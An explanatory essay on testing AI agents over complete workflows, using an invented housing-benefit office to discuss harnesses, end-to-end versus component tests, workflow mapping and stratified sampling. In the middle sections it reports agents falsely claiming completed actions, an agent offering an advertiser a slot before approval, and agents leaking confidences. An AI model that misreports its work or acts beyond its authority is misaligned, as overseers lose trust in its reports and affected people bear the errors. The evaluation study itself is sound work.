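# Testing AI automation on the complete task

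## What the complete task is, and why a good answer is not enough

Testers evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of cases and judging the results. The first language models nearly always produced text, such as an answer to an exam question or a summary of an article, and testers judged it by reading it or comparing it with a reference. Organisations now give language models work that ends in something other than text. Support desks let AI systems issue refunds, software teams let them merge code, and a bank could let one approve loans. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) uses the loan example to criticise organisations for automating single parts of a workflow in isolation, and argues that hardly anyone studies the risks this brings into the rest of the bank.

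The complete task is everything that must happen from the arrival of a piece of work to its correct effect, whoever or whatever does each step. For a loan, that includes finding the applicant's accounts, reaching a decision, getting a loan officer's signature, transferring the money and telling the applicant. An AI model may do one of these steps or most of them, but the applicant gets the loan only if all of them go right.

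### The model and the system around it

A language model takes in text and produces text, but definitions vary beyond that. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards, found the existing definitions inconsistent, and proposed their own. They define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture (how a computer combines them), and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own.

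The distinction between a model and the system around it matters for testing because only the system can act. If a model outputs "pay the applicant 450 euros", no money moves until another program turns that sentence into a transfer.

That program is the harness, the software through which a model reads files, uses tools and takes actions. It works in a loop. The harness gives the model a text containing the instructions, the case and a list of the available tools, such as a database search or a payment form. The model answers with text, which may include a request to use one of the tools. The harness checks that its permissions allow the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. People usually call a model and harness that work this way an agent.

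The model's proposals are therefore distinct from the actions the harness executes, and *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its formal description of agents. One call to the model may lead to no action or to several. So a test score measures the model and harness together. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a fixed set of command-line tasks, and the model's success rate ranged from 58% in one harness to almost 80% in another. An organisation that chooses a system by its model's published score is relying on a measurement of a different system.

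Most workflows also include people. In the plan for its ARIA evaluation programme, the US standards institute NIST widens the object of study from the model to "the combined system of models and people". This broader scope also suits any workflow in which an employee has to approve what the software proposes. Workflows also have dependencies, which are the outside systems, data sources or people that a task needs in order to finish, such as a bank's payment service or a translator. An AI workflow system in this full sense searches, calls tools, hands work to people and changes records. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts updated records, sent messages, approvals and handoffs among the results of such a system, alongside answers and documents.

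### An invented housing-benefit office

In this invented example, a city's housing-benefit office receives 10,000 applications a month. For each one, an AI system fetches the applicant's records (lease, income, household, bank account, contact details) and the current benefit rules. It then proposes either paying a certain amount or refusing, and gives reasons. A caseworker reviews the proposal on a screen and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. After approval, the system pays the benefit or records the refusal, and writes to the applicant.

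The office's rule for the amount is simple:

monthly benefit = rent − 0.3 × countable income

Wages count as income, but child support does not. One applicant, a single parent, had their rent rise from 780 to 900 euros a month when a new lease began in March. The applicant earns 1,100 euros a month from a main job and 400 euros from a weekend job, and receives 200 euros in child support. Countable income is 1,500 euros, so the correct benefit is 900 − 450 = 450 euros.

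This applicant never uses the AI system and may not know it exists. The applicant is still an affected person, meaning anyone who bears the result of the task, whether or not they use the system. The applicant's child and the landlord waiting for the rent are also affected people.

The final state is the condition of the office's records, accounts and messages when the system has finished. For this applicant, the correct final state has an award of 450 euros on file, 450 euros in the right bank account and a letter the applicant can read. It also has no side effects, meaning changes the system made other than the one that was wanted, such as overwriting a phone number.

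### One application and five failures

The search can fail first. The applicant's file holds two leases, and the system retrieves the old one. The model then subtracts 450 from 780 and proposes 330 euros. The proposal cites a real lease and applies the right rule, and its arithmetic is correct. If a test sends the proposal and the retrieved documents to a judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt passed), the judge will find that they agree and pass the attempt, even though the applicant would receive 120 euros too little every month.

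In the second failure, the system retrieves the right lease, but the model counts the child support as income. It takes 30% of 1,700 euros, which is 510, and proposes 390 euros. Any judge who knows the rule can see this mistake in the answer, so a test of written answers is well suited to finding it. The other four failures are not visible in the text.

Review was supposed to catch errors like these. The review screen for the proposal of 330 euros links to both leases, and a caseworker who opened them would see that the newer one gives a rent of 900 euros. But the caseworker has a long queue, finds the proposal well written and approves it without reading further. The log now contains a human approval. Scoring the proposal cannot reveal what happened, because its text is the same whether or not the caseworker studied it. Even the office's records would not distinguish a careless caseworker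 from a careful one in a week when every proposal happened to be right.

Suppose next that the search, the calculation and the review all go well, and the caseworker approves 450 euros. The file lists two bank accounts, and the system pays the money into the wrong one, an old joint account that the applicant's former partner still uses. The system's closing message accurately states that the office has approved the application and paid 450 euros, but the applicant has not received the money.

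Failures of this kind occur in real systems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. It had uploaded them to the project's main repository, but the request it was working on tracked a contributor's copy. Sometimes the agent never performs the action it reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. AI companies now check their own models for such false claims, and according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI cover them in the safety documents they publish with new models. The remedy is to inspect the final state instead of relying on the system's account of it. To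 find out whether an agent sent an email, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, would check the mail server's log rather than ask the model.

The last failure is in the letter. The money has arrived in the right account. The letter gives the correct amount and asks the applicant to send proof of the weekend job within 14 days, or the office will stop the benefit. A judge who scored the letter for correctness and tone would have given it full marks, but it is in the city's official language, which the applicant can barely read. A note in the file mentions this, but nobody connected the note to the step that writes letters. The applicant does not reply, and on the fifteenth day the payments stop. The office now has the applicant on record as having failed to cooperate.

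### End-to-end tests and component tests

An evaluation set is a collection of cases for testing a system, with rules for judging each one. Testers can use the cases for an end-to-end test, which runs the whole system and judges the final result, or for a component test, which examines one step alone, such as the search or the model's written answer.

For the invented office, an end-to-end test would start with a copy of its databases that contains the single parent's file. The testers submit the application, let the system run, have a caseworker review the proposal as usual, and compare the final state with the correct one. A component test needs much less. To test the search, the testers give it the application and check which lease it returns. The table compares the two kinds of test on each of the five failures.

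| Failure in the invented office | What an end-to-end test registers | Component test that isolates the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns the old lease | 330 euros paid, 450 due | Give the search a file with two leases and check which one it returns |
| Model counts child support | 390 euros paid, 450 due | Give the model the correct documents and check the amount |
| Caseworker approves without reading | Nothing, unless the proposal was wrong | Give caseworkers proposals with known errors and count how many they stop |
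| Payment goes to the old account | No money in the right account | Give the payment step an approved decision and a file with two accounts |
| Applicant cannot read the letter | A letter sent; the fault appears only if the judge also checks the language | Give the letter step a file with a language note and check what it writes |

A system can fail even when all its components pass their tests, as the fourth row shows. Suppose the search returns every bank account on file, oldest first. It passes its test because the right account is on the list. The payment step uses the first account it receives, and it passes because each of its test files contained only one account. When the two steps run together, the payment goes to the former partner. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes the same pattern in a travel-booking system with separate agents for planning, flights, hotels and notifications. Each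 agent can handle its assignment correctly and the booking can still fail, because the assignment was wrong or the steps came in the wrong order.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five steps goes right in 98% of cases, that the steps fail independently, and that no later step repairs an earlier fault. All five steps then go right in about 90.4% of cases (0.98⁵), so about 960 of every 10,000 monthly applications have something wrong. The true number could be lower, since caseworkers catch some errors and several faults may fall on the same difficult file, or higher, since the calculation leaves out faults in the handovers between steps. Testers have to run the whole system to measure how many applications actually go wrong.

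Component tests help the office find what to repair, even though the applicant only cares about the result. If an end-to-end test ends with a payment of 330 euros, the testers know that something failed but not which part. Gorinova and colleagues point out that without component-level results, developers have to change parts one at a time and rerun everything, and a single run can take hours. Component tests may also find more failures. *AgentEval* (2026) compared the two approaches on three workflows in commercial use. Checking each step detected roughly twice the share of failures that end-to-end evaluation did, though the workflows were mostly simple sequences and an AI model did the scoring.

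The other reason is that a system can reach the right result by accident. Suppose the search returns the old lease and misses the payslip from the weekend job. The model subtracts 30% of 1,100 euros from 780 euros and gets 450 euros, which is the correct benefit because the two errors cancel. The end-to-end test passes, but both faults remain for the next applicant, whose errors will not cancel. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) warn of such cancellations in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, and of agents that skip a required step and still get the right answer. For critical applications, they want a process checklist as well as an outcome score.

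There is real disagreement about whether to grade the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises testers to grade what an agent produced and to be wary of prescribing its path, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. For the benefit office, the answer probably depends on the step. The order in which the system opens documents doesn't matter as long as it finds the right ones. But the city promised applicants that a person would look at each decision, so an application that skipped the caseworker's review has failed even if the amount is correct.

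End-to-end tests also take more resources than component tests. The office can test the search on thousands of files after every software change. An end-to-end test needs something close to the live system, realistic applications, control over the bank's payment service and a caseworker's time. It also has to be repeated, because a model can respond differently to the same case on another day. Huo and colleagues add that practical tools for such tests remain scarce. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using end-to-end tests to establish overall quality and component tests to decide where to focus improvements, and this approach seems right for the office too.

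Neither kind of test covers a case that nobody thought to include. If every file in the evaluation set has one lease, one bank account and an applicant who reads the official language, the office could run both every night and still miss three of the five failures: the outdated lease, the payment to the old account and the letter that the applicant cannot read.

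## Listing every step, person and decision before writing test cases

Testers who start by writing cases will mostly think of ordinary ones, such as an application that arrives complete and needs a single decision. Describing the work first is better, because they can then check, for each step, whether the evaluation set contains a case that would fail if that step went wrong. The description should draw on the people who do the work, on the office's logs and on complaints.

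### Watching people work

A written procedure is a natural place to start, but it usually describes work in which nothing is missing. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) compared such a procedure with recordings of staff in a corporate accounting office. On paper, paying a supplier took seven steps, which amounted to keeping a copy of the purchase order, waiting for the delivery record and the invoice, checking the three against each other, paying, and filing everything together.

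The recorded case began with a supplier's reminder that two items from an order of eight were unpaid. The purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the paid invoices listed only two, which left four items with no record of an invoice or payment. After a long search, the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only a second page, and that the tax on it was too high for the item it listed. The missing first page must have covered the other four items, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, ask for the page, and offer to pay the overdue invoice in return.

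None of this appears in the seven steps. It would also be hard to see in the finished file, because staff fill in the records afterwards so that a stranger can follow them. Testers who take their cases from the procedure or from closed files would therefore leave out the hardest part of the job. Suchman thought that fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable. AI agents can now search folders and write to suppliers, so testers need to find out how well the agents do these tasks.

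When experts describe their work, they can leave out most of the decisions they make. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three experts taught an emergency airway operation with a full list of its steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Interviewers who prompted them for more detail raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. Three experts and one operation are weak evidence for a general claim, but testers need to know about the kind of decisions these experts left out.

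*Contextual inquiry*, UK government guidance for developers of digital health products, recommends watching people in their normal workplace. The observer interrupts when someone does something unclear, and at the end describes the work back to that person for correction. In the guidance's example, nine university office workers who processed expense claims tried to gather everything beforehand but often needed papers or files they had not anticipated. A weakness of the method is that its results depend on the observer's skill and interpretation. The guidance suggests that two researchers analyse the notes and compare results. In the invented benefit office, the observer should sit with the people who open the post and answer the phone as well as with the caseworkers.

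### Reading logs and complaints

A few days of observation will miss events that happen only a few times a year, but logs can cover several years. The benefit office would search its logs for applications that went back and forth between staff, payments that someone reversed, and files that nobody touched for weeks. Logs rarely record why these things happened, so the testers should ask the caseworkers about a few cases of each kind.

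Complaints are especially useful for finding things that should have happened and didn't. *Housing benefit claims*, a fact sheet from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, includes examples such as failing to recognise a letter as an appeal, sending an appeal on late and paying the wrong person. The ombudsman's *Luton Borough Council (23 016 145)* deals with a complaint that the council took over six years to forward a benefit appeal to a tribunal. The ombudsman said this should have taken no more than four weeks, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls on council to tackle backlog of benefits cases*. The investigation also found 68 appeals still waiting, the oldest from 2019.

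A judge scoring the council's written decisions could not have found this fault, because it lay in what happened to the appeals afterwards. The case also suggests that complaints understate a problem, since investigating one complaint revealed dozens of similar delays. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations wait for complaints about their agent and then reproduce each failure by hand. An office replacing a manual process can instead learn from complaints about the old process before the AI system handles any applications.

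### What to record for each step

For each step, the testers write down its input, its output, who has the authority to decide, what can go wrong and who bears the consequences. They should look especially for work that written procedures leave out: noticing that something needs doing, asking for missing facts, waiting for approval, keeping information confidential and handing work over. The table shows part of the list for the invented benefit office.

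| Step | Input | Output | Who has authority | What can go wrong | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the work | A letter that objects to a refusal but never uses the word "appeal" | An open appeal | Any caseworker may open one | Someone files the letter as general correspondence | The applicant, who may miss the deadline |
| Ask for missing facts | A file without proof of the weekend job | A request the applicant can read | The caseworker, who also sets the deadline | The request is in the wrong language, or the office already has the proof | The applicant, whose payments stop |
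| Find the rent | Two leases | The rent in the current lease | The benefit rules settle which lease counts | The system uses the old lease | The applicant and the landlord |
| Wait for approval | A proposal of 450 euros | Approval, a correction or a return | The caseworker alone | The system tells the applicant the amount before the caseworker has agreed | The applicant, who may rely on it |
| Keep confidences | An email from the former partner asking whether the applicant receives benefit | A reply that gives nothing away | Only the applicant may permit disclosure | The reply confirms that a file exists | The applicant and the child |
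| Hand over | An appeal the office cannot settle | A complete file at the tribunal, with confirmation that it arrived | The caseworker sends it and the tribunal decides | The file waits in a queue that nobody checks | The applicant, who goes without the benefit |

The authority column takes the most care because people often know the limits of their job without having read them. In the row on confidences, replying "I can't discuss that application" tells the former partner that there is an application, even though it sounds like a proper refusal. A caseworker might know to reply that the office never says whether anyone has applied. The testers should record that rule and where the system could learn it. If the rule isn't written anywhere, the office has to write it down before it can fairly count a breach as the system's failure.

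Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, draw on organisation theory for a set of conditions that make simple work difficult. They give the example of an employee who has to determine other employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other people, and some of them conflict. Their six conditions work well as questions to ask about each row:

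- Which other work does this step depend on?
- Who has the necessary knowledge?
- Who may decide?
- What has to happen first, or by a certain date?
- Do the people involved want different things?
- What could change while the work is under way?

In the benefit office, the last question might reveal that an applicant's rent can rise between the proposal and the approval.

The list should cover the process before and after the AI system is introduced, because the system adds work, such as reading its proposals and repairing its mistakes. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends a similar record for auditing claims that AI helps workers. That record would include the original process, the agent's authority, the points where people can override the agent, the recovery procedures, and the total human effort, including verification and repair.

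Once they have the list, the testers can run a few applications through the system and mark which human steps it skipped. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares people and agents on the same tasks, warns that an agent can meet the grading criteria and still omit critical steps. Some omissions will be harmless, but the office should judge each one.

### What published tests cover

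Most published results come from benchmarks, which are evaluation sets that many developers share. An organisation might use these results to fill in some rows of its list, but two surveys suggest that benchmarks would leave many of the office's rows empty.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 interactive agent tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the jobs and activities in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is an estimated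 70% digital and made up 0.3%. The activities in the benchmarks were mostly getting information and working with computers, and very few involved interacting with other people.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to programming tasks being easy to state and their results being easy to check. Their survey measures which kinds of work have been tested, so the benefit office cannot use it to judge whether an agent that repairs software would also handle appeals well. But a high average score across these benchmarks is mostly evidence about other kinds of work.

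Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for their six organisational conditions, and only 118 (23%) claimed to include any. Only 27 included authority, and four required knowledge that colleagues held. The share claiming at least one condition rose from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026. A language model classified the benchmarks from their papers, so it may have missed conditions that the tasks contain but the papers don't mention.

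### Whether one part of the work predicts another

Gaps in coverage would matter less if a system's performance on tested work reliably predicted its performance on the rest. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. It receives a position, a folder of background material and an inbox, but no assigned task. Language models play its colleagues, who have their own authority and goals. The 100 simulated days contain 566 checks, each on one thing the agent must do or must not do. Eleven models went through every day three times.

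The agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can pass alone with what it has, and 69.7% of the organisational checks, where the right action depends on other people. They passed only 61.3% of the organisational checks on protecting confidences and treating colleagues fairly.

In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. The best agent updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know, but in two of its three attempts it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. All three attempts would have passed a test of the finished schedule. The strongest agents often failed this way, passing every technical check in 79% of their failed runs on tasks that had both technical and non-technical checks.

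The absolute numbers need some caution because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones. The gap between technical and organisational checks is more reliable, because it appeared in all 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort. People found discretion difficult too. The average agent beat professionals who did the same simulated work by 26 percentage points on technical checks but by one point on discretion and fairness, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison favoured the agents, since the professionals were new to the company and their clock ran at eight times normal speed.

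Barres and colleagues also asked whether a model's general capability predicts its conduct. They compared models' pass rates with their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Over 15 models, the correlation was 0.30 for checks on keeping confidences and 0.87 for all other checks. Squaring these correlations shows that the index accounts for about 9% of the differences between models in keeping confidences and 76% in the other checks.

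A general score may therefore be a fair guide to which model will do better at most of this work, including much of its organisational side, but a poor guide to which one will keep a secret. Stronger models did keep more secrets on the whole, with the three strongest configurations failing 31.4% of these checks and the three weakest failing 48.2%. These results come from 36 checks in 27 tasks, and human reviewers and the automated judge agreed less often on these checks than on the others. The benefit office still has good reason to test directly whether an agent keeps secrets, especially as the most common failure on discretion was the one in the invented email, where the agent declined to share something but gave the secret away in its wording.

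The same experiments show why the list has to state who may decide what. A judge who doesn't know the limits of a job can easily approve a breach of them. When five of the models graded runs without seeing the checks, four of them objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. In the advertiser case, the models sometimes described the unapproved offer in their explanations and endorsed it.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests the step of noticing what work needs doing. It simulates a company and scatters 120 tasks through the mail, chats, calendars and files of 44 employees, among finished requests and requests meant for colleagues. The agent first lists the tasks an employee still has to do. It then uses a separate session to carry out each real task it found, and a program compares the workspace before and after. A task the agent never noticed scores zero. Average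 scores for the 17 models ranged from 0.23 to 0.70.

The models lost points at different stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to notice about half of the tasks, a weakness that would have stayed hidden if the test had given each model its tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh overall because it often stopped to ask a question instead of finishing. That problem would not have shown up in a test that only measured whether models noticed them.

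A test of execution is only partial evidence of how well a model notices work. The share of real tasks that a model found correlated with the quality of its execution at 0.65, so a model that does the work well will probably also find a good deal of it. Precision, which falls when a model lists finished requests or other people's work as its own, correlated with execution at only 0.27. Both figures are rough because they come from 17 models. False alarms also didn't lower the overall score. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated 88% of the closed requests it listed as if they were still open. In the benefit office, reopening a settled application could lead to a second payment, so the office would also need a test case for that.

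### How far out to test

There is a good case for keeping tests narrow. Component tests need few resources and show which step failed, while each extra person or outside service makes results harder to repeat and explain. Barres and colleagues want benchmarks to include more of the organisation, but accept that holding the organisation constant can be essential for measuring technical skill. Wide tests are also laborious to build. For CoworkerBench, coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks. The researchers reviewed 510 of them, revised the most promising over at least two weeks and kept 100.

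A narrow test often begins after somebody has done the hard part. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval, a well-known benchmark of professional work, for this. In one GDPval task, the agent receives a packet of sources and has to edit a news story. In a survey of workers, reporters most wanted to delegate checking facts across sources, which happens before such a packet exists. JobBench therefore starts from a folder of files that may contradict each other, and the best of 36 combinations of model and harness scored 45.9%. But JobBench still supplies the folder and a written request, so somebody has already noticed that the work needs doing and collected most of the material.

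A workflow can also fail even when every narrow test passes. *Building an internal agent* describes adding end-to-end tests for this reason, although the project's automated code checks all worked well.

Testers can still locate faults in a wide test by scoring it stage by stage. Chen and colleagues, for example, separate tasks that the agent never found from tasks that it found but failed to complete. Testers can also keep the application the same and vary one condition at a time. The benefit office could run the single parent's application once with a complete file, once without the payslip from the weekend job, and once with the former partner's email arriving halfway through. If only the version with the email fails, the testers know to examine how the system handles that email.

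The cost and instability of wide tests are harder objections to answer. They are reasons to have fewer wide tests than narrow ones and to choose the wide cases to match the real mix of work, but they don't justify leaving a step untested when a failure there could stop someone's benefit.

For the invented office, the test could sensibly start when a message arrives in any form, even if nobody has labelled it as an application or an appeal. It would end when the money is in the right account and the applicant has a letter they can read, or when the tribunal confirms that it has the file. The test leaves out the tribunal's decision, because neither the AI system nor the caseworkers make it. It also leaves out the landlord's response to late rent, though the landlord stays on the list as an affected person. Where a test leaves out a real-world step, the office should write down what it assumes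 about that step, for instance that the bank completes each transfer on the same day. If the logs or a complaint later show that an assumption was wrong, the office can add a case that includes the missing step.

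## Choosing cases that represent the real work

A list of steps shows testers which kinds of case to include, but not how common each kind is. If the invented benefit office wrote one test case for every row of its list, an appeal would affect the score as much as a routine renewal, even though the office handles 35 renewals for every appeal. To estimate how often the system will succeed on real work, testers need a sample of that work and a record of how each case got into the sample.

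### Dividing the work into strata

The simplest sample is a random draw from recent cases. Recent cases reflect the current rules and applicants, and a random draw stops testers from favouring tidy files. But a small random sample may contain hardly any cases of a rare kind. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a test of AI systems that amend patent claims, gives this as the reason for not simply drawing 100 cases at random from a pool of 4,270. Some legal grounds for rejection made up 6–10% of the pool, so the draw could easily have included fewer than five examples of each. In the benefit office, appeals make up 2% of cases, so a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.

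Testers can choose cases that represent the real work by dividing it into strata, which are kinds of case such as renewals or appeals. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes the procedure for testing AI products. The testers ask someone who knows the field which features of a case might affect the system, such as the type of transaction or the region. They use past records to find each stratum's share of the work, and then draw cases at random within each stratum. Every case has to belong to exactly one stratum, so the testers also need a rule for cases that fit more than one. For example, if appeals and cases with conflicting records are separate strata, the rule might count an appeal with conflicting records as an appeal.

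The testers can then combine the results:

real success rate = sum over strata of (share of work × success rate)

### What happens when a tenth of the work is missing

In the invented office, the 10,000 monthly applications include renewals and appeals. The table gives each stratum's share of the applications and how often the system's proposal is right before a caseworker reviews it. The single parent with two leases and two bank accounts belongs to the conflicting-records stratum.

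| Stratum | Share of work | Cases a month | Proposals that are right | Wrong proposals a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 70% | 7,000 | 96% | 280 |
| New claims | 20% | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Conflicting records | 8% | 800 | 60% | 320 |
| Appeals | 2% | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| All work | 100% | 10,000 | 90.8% | 920 |

The formula gives 67.2 + 18.0 + 4.8 + 0.8 = 90.8%. If the evaluation set held only renewals and new claims, in their real proportions, the result would be (67.2 + 18.0) / 0.90 = 94.7%. A manager who applied that figure to all 10,000 cases would expect about 530 wrong proposals a month, but the system would produce 920. Of those, 440, or 48%, would come from the tenth of the work that the evaluation set omitted.

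The two scores differ by 3.9 percentage points. The difference equals the omitted share multiplied by the gap between the success rates on tested and omitted cases, or 0.10 × (94.7 − 56.0). Leaving out a small stratum therefore changes the estimate little if the system handles it about as well as the rest, but cases are often missing because they are difficult.

If the office knows what share it left out, it can calculate, without testing more cases, how wrong the score might be. The real success rate would be 85.2% if every omitted proposal were wrong and 95.2% if every one were right. An honest report of the two-stratum test would give that range.

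The omission also misdirects repairs. Developers who saw only the first two strata would probably work on renewals, which produce most of the visible errors. Eliminating all of those errors would prevent 280 wrong proposals a month, fewer than the 320 that come from conflicting records.

The shares can change while the system stays the same. If a new rule doubled appeals to 4% of the work and renewals fell to 68%, the success rate would drop to 89.7%. The office could calculate this from its existing test results if it kept the strata separate and continued updating the shares after release.

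### Testing more of the rare cases

Suppose the office can test 400 cases. If it draws them in proportion to the real work, it gets 280 renewals, 80 new claims, 32 cases with conflicting records and eight appeals. With only eight appeals, a single result changes the success rate on appeals by 12.5 percentage points. The office could instead oversample the rare kinds by testing 100 cases of each kind.

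With the success rates in the table, 286 of those 400 proposals would be right, or 71.5%. This understates the success rate on the office's real work, because appeals make up a quarter of the sample but only 2% of the month's cases. To correct for this, the testers weight each tested case by the number of real cases it represents. A renewal counts for 70 of the month's cases, a new claim for 20, a case with conflicting records for eight and an appeal for two. The weighted total is 9,080 right proposals out of 10,000, which is 90.8% again.

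The correction can be just as large in real studies. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses in skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. Skills that came with their own scripts made up 11.5% of the collection but 40% of the sample, because the researchers wanted enough of them to study. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Weighting reduced this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan of the whole collection found. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), one stratum was 3.6% of the population and a third of the sample. The paper sensibly requires anyone who reports an average across strata to state whether it is weighted.

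Oversampling appeals makes their success rate more precise but the overall rate less so. With 100 appeals instead of eight, the standard error (roughly, how far an estimate from a sample typically falls from the truth) of the success rate on appeals drops from 17 points to 5. But the sample now has only 100 renewals, which count most toward the overall rate, so the standard error of that rate rises from 1.3 to 1.6 points.

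Neyman allocation, a classical statistical method, gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of cases. It makes the number of cases from each stratum proportional to the stratum's share multiplied by the standard deviation of results within it. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) uses this method to choose which users to simulate in a product trial. For the benefit office, the formula gives about 223 renewals, 97 new claims, 64 cases with conflicting records and 16 appeals. Sixteen is still too few to judge how the system handles appeals. Since a mistake on appeal can leave someone without money for months, the office should set a minimum number of appeals and accept a slightly less precise average. The same reasoning applies to groups of applicants, such as those who need a translator.

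Some researchers would not weight tasks by frequency. In *LifeVal*, a test of AI assistants for everyday life, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) point out that people seldom prepare taxes or choose health insurance, but that both matter a great deal. They asked 3,837 Americans how much they would have paid over a year for a perfect digital assistant's help with various activities, and used the answers to decide which tasks to build. This method would work badly for the benefit office, because applicants with little money would name low prices for help they urgently need. A simpler solution is to report the frequency-weighted average together with the success rate in each stratum, so that readers can see if the system does well on renewals but badly on appeals.

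### Why difficult cases go missing

Appeals can drop out of the invented office's evaluation set without anyone deciding to exclude them, because each stage of building the set removes the cases that are awkward to handle at that stage.

Some cases are hard to collect. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, built tests from 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an AI agent, for tasks such as editing files and fixing code. They took more care than most to preserve the mix of work, drawing candidates before filtering for quality, keeping common categories at their real share and guaranteeing rare ones a minimum number. Even so, only 281 tasks remained. Tasks that depended on private services, login credentials or unstable outside resources were more likely to drop out, and the researchers removed tasks that required subjective judgement because no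 program could score them.

Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the original sessions and found a close match in the type of task, the number of user messages and the use of tools. This is good evidence that no major category was lost, but it can't show that the remaining tasks in each category are as hard as those that were lost. Similarly, if the benefit office tested only appeals with complete files, it would have the right number of appeals and still overestimate the success rate.

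For other cases, the right answer is hard to establish. A caseworker can check a renewal with unchanged rent and income in a few minutes, but the correct outcome of an appeal may be unknown until a tribunal decides. A team with a deadline will tend to fill the test set with renewals.

The AI system can also influence which cases get labels. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-screening system that sends doubtful items to human reviewers and passes the rest automatically. Reviewers usually label the items they receive, but many of the automatic passes never get a label, so the labelled items don't represent all the traffic. To correct for this, evaluators can audit some of the automatic passes at random, with a known probability, and weight each audited item by the inverse of that probability. To find errors its caseworkers hadn't noticed, the benefit office could ask a second caseworker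 to recheck a randomly chosen one in every 50 approved proposals and count each error found as 50.

Finally, some cases never reach the log. Yang and colleagues note that usage data cannot include tasks that people don't think to ask for. The benefit office's log would also lack people who gave up on the form.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faces these gaps when it estimates fraud and error in benefits. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its staff reviewed a stratified random sample of 2,976 Housing Benefit claims and abandoned another 514 after selecting them. The most common reason, in 223 cases, was recent or planned activity on the claim. For some other benefits, this category includes appeals and renewals. New claims are also under-represented because they take time to become available for sampling. DWP samples only claims in payment,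 so the sample excludes people whose claims it wrongly refused and people who never applied.

DWP calculates how much the missing cases could matter. It doubled and halved the assumed error rate among new claims, and for every benefit except Universal Credit the estimated overpayment rate changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. For refused claims to Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, a deliberately extreme assumption raised the estimated underpayment rate by only 1.1 percentage points. The reasoning is weaker for Housing Benefit. Local authorities process those applications, so DWP could not obtain the number of refusals. It assumed that their effect was negligible, as it had found for other benefits.

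The same reassurance doesn't apply to the invented office, because its missing cases make up a tenth of the work and the system gets 44% of them wrong.

### How ShellBench turned ten million requests into 100 tasks

Even testers with a full log have to reduce it to a manageable number of cases. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped requests with similar meanings into clusters, and the researchers kept the 250 largest. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read 100 requests from each cluster, judged 233 of the clusters coherent and wrote a short scenario for each of those.

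Developers turned the scenarios into 100 tasks. They invented the files a user might have, including emails, receipts, calendars and outdated web pages, and wrote the criteria for judging the result. Two people checked each set of files, and two senior reviewers checked each finished task.

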